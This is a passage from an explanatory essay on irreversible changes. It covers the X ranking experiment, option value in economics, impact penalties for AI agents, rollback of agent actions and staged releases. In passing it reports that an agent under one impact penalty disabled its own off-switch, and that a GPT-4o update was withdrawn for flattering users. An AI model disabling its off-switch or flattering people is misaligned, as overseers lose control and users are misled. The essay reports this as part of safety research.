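| Political attitudes | 0.12 SD more conservative | No significant change |
| Following conservative activists | 0.18 SD more likely | No significant change |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 SD higher | No significant change |
| Party loyalty and affective polarisation | No significant change | No significant change |

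The index of attitudes covers policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Among those who switched the algorithm on, 25% called the investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

People who switched the algorithm off did not move back. Their estimated change was 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, and the published figures imply a margin of error from about −0.03 to 0.06. The study was therefore large enough to detect a reversal of 0.12 standard deviations.

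Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often. People new to the algorithm began following conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so their chronological feeds still contained those accounts' posts.

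The researchers also found that after seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed off it. Only a small part of the sample supplied this data, however. The same mechanism could help explain why the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from removing engagement-based ranking. Participants may already have been following the accounts the ranking had led them to.

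The researchers inferred persistence by comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds, not by switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Those who chose the chronological feed were older, better educated and heavier users of X. The results held after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but the groups may have differed in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much control they wanted over what they saw. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) states that the accounts users followed explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, but Gauthier and colleagues claim only that these accounts help explain it.

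The study does not show how long the effect lasts, as Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). In the same article, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the algorithm amplified whatever political content was most engaging, which happened to be conservative at the time. The effect could be the opposite elsewhere.

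A shift towards conservative positions is not in itself a harm, but the experiment suggests that the effects of a ranking, whatever their direction, can persist after it is switched off. If so, a law requiring chronological feeds would help new users, who have not yet chosen accounts to follow, more than existing ones. A platform could also show users which accounts they found through its recommendations and offer to unfollow them, although Gauthier and colleagues did not test this.

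### The value of waiting

If a change may be impossible to undo, it can be better to wait until people know more. Two economics papers from 1974 made this argument precise: Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

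Suppose a change earns 10 now. In the next period it will either earn 20 or lose 40, with equal chances, and everyone will learn which before that period starts.

| Choice | Now | Later, if good | Later, if bad | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch with no way back | 10 | 20 | −40 | 0 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Launch with a way back | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Let $B$ be the later result if the change is in place. Following the derivation in Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), the value of keeping the decision open is

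$$E[\max(B, 0)] - \max(E[B], 0) = 10 - 0 = 10.$$

The first term is the average result of deciding after learning $B$, and the second is the result of deciding now from the average of $B$, which is −10. The difference is never negative and does not depend on anyone disliking risk.

A launch that can be undone is worth $20 - c/2$, where $c$ is the loss from withdrawing it in the bad case. This is better than waiting if $c$ is below 20, but no better than an irreversible launch if $c$ is 40.

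All this assumes that whoever can withdraw the change also bears the loss. Suppose the loss of 40 combines a gain of 20 for the company with a loss of 60 for its neighbours. The company then earns 10 now and 20 later whatever happens, so it will launch the change and never withdraw it. The average total falls back to 0 even though the change is perfectly reversible. Reversibility protects outsiders only if they, or someone acting for them, can make the company withdraw the change.

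The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, notes that delaying a decision gains nothing if no new information can resolve the uncertainty. Delay can also do irreversible damage. Postponing limits on greenhouse gases avoids unrecoverable spending but allows more warming.

Evidence on the size of this value is thin and mixed. In a study of Costa Rican forests described by the OECD, uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary factors such as the forests' worth to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, giving up the chance to learn more accounted for over 75% of what they would pay. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the theoretical case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption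 from one period to another.

### Machines that keep options open

AI researchers have tried to build similar caution into an agent's objective by penalising actions that close off options. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a penalty based on counting the situations an agent can no longer reach.

In a simple example, a robot is in an empty room of three squares by three with a box it can push but not pull. While the box is in the middle, the robot can reach any of the 72 combinations of its own position and the box's. Once the box is against a wall, the robot can only slide it along that wall, and once the box is in a corner, the robot can never move it.

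| Where the robot leaves the box | Combinations it can still reach | Penalty for losing the starting position | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a wall | 24 | 1 | 0.67 |
| In a corner | 8 | 1 | 0.89 |

The simpler penalty, in the third column, depends only on whether the robot can restore the starting position. It treats the wall and the corner alike, so once the box is against the wall the robot has no reason to keep it out of the corner. Relative reachability is the average loss over all situations:

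$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s_0; s) - R(s_1; s),\; 0\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all situations, $s_1$ is the present one and $s_0$ is what it would have been if the robot had done nothing. $R(x; s)$ is 1 if the robot can get from $x$ to $s$ and 0 otherwise. In a similar but larger puzzle, Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent with this penalty took a slightly longer route to avoid trapping a box in a corner, while an agent with the simpler penalty trapped the box.

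Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure options by goals instead of situations, a method they call attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent some extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them. The agent maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

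where $R$ is the reward for its actual task, $Q_i$ is how well it could still achieve extra goal $i$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If one extra goal is to have the box in the top left corner, pushing it against the bottom wall makes that goal impossible and costs the robot some reward.

The extra goals can be random. In one set of tests, five were enough, apparently because damage such as trapping a box interferes with many goals, including ones the designer never thought of. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, later used a single random goal in much larger simulated worlds, where the agent avoided many side effects.

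An agent's behaviour depends heavily on what the designer compares its actions with. If the designer uses the starting situation, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. If the designer uses a world in which the agent never acted, an agent that earns a reward for saving a vase may then put it back in danger, because the vase would have broken in that world. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems but can miss delayed effects, which is why an agent using one version of attainable utility preservation disabled its own off-switch.

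Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. The agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Computing relative reachability exactly is impractical beyond tiny grids, since it requires comparing every pair of situations.

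Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans concluded in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that important problems remained unsolved. More recent proposals adjust the penalty's strength while the agent is in use (*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, 2026) or combine the penalty with higher-priority goals such as deferring to people (Nayebi, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*).

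These methods measure the agent's options and not other people's, which is their main weakness in dealing with external costs. A warehouse system that could replace an injured picker the next morning would lose almost none of its ability to pursue other goals, even if she lost much of hers.

An agent can also learn from experience which actions are hard to undo. A film of a breaking egg looks wrong when played backwards, whereas a film of someone crossing a room looks normal. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to predict which of two moments from an agent's past came first. If the network can predict this confidently, the step between them is probably hard to reverse. The designer can then block such steps, or penalise them so that the agent takes them only for a large enough reward.

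In a simulation where walking on grass ruined it, blocking actions judged irreversible let an agent learn to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass, though it learned more slowly. However, the network had first trained on records of an agent moving at random, which presumably ruined grass too. The method can also misjudge reversible actions. If an agent always visits one place before another, the trip between them will look irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that comparing only moments close together in time can miss that an action is reversible when undoing it takes many steps. In one position from Grinsztajn and colleagues' tests with the box-pushing game Sokoban, undoing a single push took at least 17 moves.

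### Undoing what AI agents do

AI agents now edit files, send messages and make payments, so developers need to know which of these actions they can undo. An agent's own memory is easier to restore. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a new version of the whole memory after every change, so a user can return to any earlier version, but it does not try to undo the agent's effects on outside services. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent and its working environment to an earlier checkpoint, while letting the agent remember what went wrong. *Revisable by Design* (2026) states more generally that developers can always roll back an agent's context, but only some of its effects on the world.

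*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds it rarer still for outside effects such as payments. Some systems compensate for an action instead of reversing it. SagaLLM, described in *POLAR* (2026), prepares a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. For example, if an agent booked a hotel and then found no flights, it would cancel the booking, perhaps for a fee.

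Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the previous state in full, the agent must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A deleted public message fails the last condition because its readers may remember it. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents use. Of those that do more than read information, 57% went into the least reversible of five classes. These ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI system, about half stayed the same and most of the rest moved to a less reversible class.

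Experiments with files show that undoing one change can destroy a later one. An agent edited a file, a colleague then added to it, and the researchers restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This returned the file to its original state but erased the colleague's addition. Merging the versions preserved the addition when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they overlapped, the software left the conflict unresolved.

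Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs to see when a gate based on reversibility would have asked a person for approval. It would have asked before all 29 harmful actions that they could trace to an attack, compared with 18 for a rule that only distinguished reading from writing. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it would have made 1,904 requests, only nine more than that rule. But all 11 additional catches came from treating visits to websites as possible leaks. A replay also cannot show whether people would have refused the requests, and someone who gets three requests every two runs may start approving them without looking.

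### Planning for mistakes

A staged release exposes a small group first. In the earlier example, suppose the only way to learn the outcome is to launch, and anyone exposed in the first period cannot go back. Waiting is then worth 0, because nobody learns anything. Launching to 10% of people earns 1 now. If the change goes well, everyone gets it and it earns 20. If it goes badly, the loss is 4 instead of 40. The average total is 1 + 10 − 2 = 9, almost as good as learning the outcome without launching.

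The first group to get a change has to be large enough, and the trial long enough, to reveal any harm. Facebook's test of a feed with fewer quality terms looked good after a month but bad after two years. A small trial also won't show effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes.

Keeping the old version lets a company go back quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o, but this could not undo any impulsive decisions the flattery had already encouraged. If X wanted to reverse the effects of its ranking as well as the ranking itself, it would need a record of whom each user followed beforehand. But simply restoring that list would remove accounts that users had since chosen to follow for their own reasons.

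Old versions of a system are less useful once the people who knew how to work with them have left, such as a librarian who knew which readers needed large print.

An expiry date ends a change automatically unless those who want to keep it make a case for renewal. This helps when the people harmed by the change are too scattered to campaign for repeal. Renewal can become a formality, so the rule should state in advance what evidence renewal requires. Expiry dates can apply to restrictions too, such as the 180-day limits on data centres that some American towns approved in November 2026.

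Reactivating a wrongly suspended worker's account does not undo the effects of the suspension. The EU's new rules give workers a right to human review, and reactivation takes seconds, but a driver who earns £600 a week loses £1,800 in a three-week suspension and may miss a car payment. To restore her position, the company would have to pay her lost earnings and any resulting charges, repair her rating and correct whatever it told others about her. If it has to pay for all this, it also has a reason to check more carefully before suspending anyone.

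Some harms have no remedy of this kind. For these, an organisation could set a yearly budget for how much irreversible harm it may risk, subtract the expected harm of each decision, and stop taking such risks when the budget runs out. Unlike a charge, a budget does not let the organisation justify one person's permanent injury by a gain elsewhere. As with other caps, though, managers may treat the limit as permission to risk that much harm. Someone independent would also have to estimate the risks, since a company could fit more decisions within the budget by assuming that every risk is small.

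### A back injury, a data centre and a gradual change

A warehouse can lower its target for items per hour overnight, but a picker's injured back may never fully recover. Compensation can replace her wages but can't restore her physical abilities. Staged release also works badly here. Suppose a faster pace doubles the yearly risk of a lasting back injury from 1% to 2%. In a three-month trial with 1,000 people, the expected number of these injuries rises from 2.5 to 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A larger trial would give a clearer answer, but more people would be injured. Companies therefore need to watch for earlier signs of trouble, such as reports of pain, and limit the pace before anyone has proved the harm.

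The best time to object to a data centre is before construction. Suppose one costs $100 million to build, earns $120 million more than its running costs over its lifetime, and does $50 million of harm to its neighbours. Before construction, its net value is 120 − 100 − 50 = −$30 million, so the town should refuse it. Once it is built, nobody can recover the $100 million. Closing it would then give up $120 million to avoid $50 million of harm, so keeping it open is better overall.

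The neighbours' bargaining position gets worse at the same moment. They can protect themselves by agreeing limits on noise and water use in advance, requiring a deposit to cover the building's removal, or having the company build one hall at a time. Some effects are easier to reverse than others. Shutting down an on-site gas plant stops its exhaust at once, but it doesn't undo people's past exposure to the fumes, and customers may still be paying for the power lines.

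A series of small changes can have a lasting effect even if each is easy to reverse. If a platform raises the weight on replies by 1% a week, the weight doubles in about 70 weeks. A rule that blocks only large changes would never apply, and a test that compares each week's feed with the previous week's would probably miss the effect, because detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

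To catch this kind of drift, the platform could keep a randomised holdout group on the original weight, or count all the steps against a single budget. It would also have to act early, because although it could restore the old weight in an afternoon after 70 weeks, publishers might by then have changed what they write and users might have changed whom they follow. Users can undo each follow with a tap, but the people in the X experiment who switched the algorithm off mostly left their follows unchanged.
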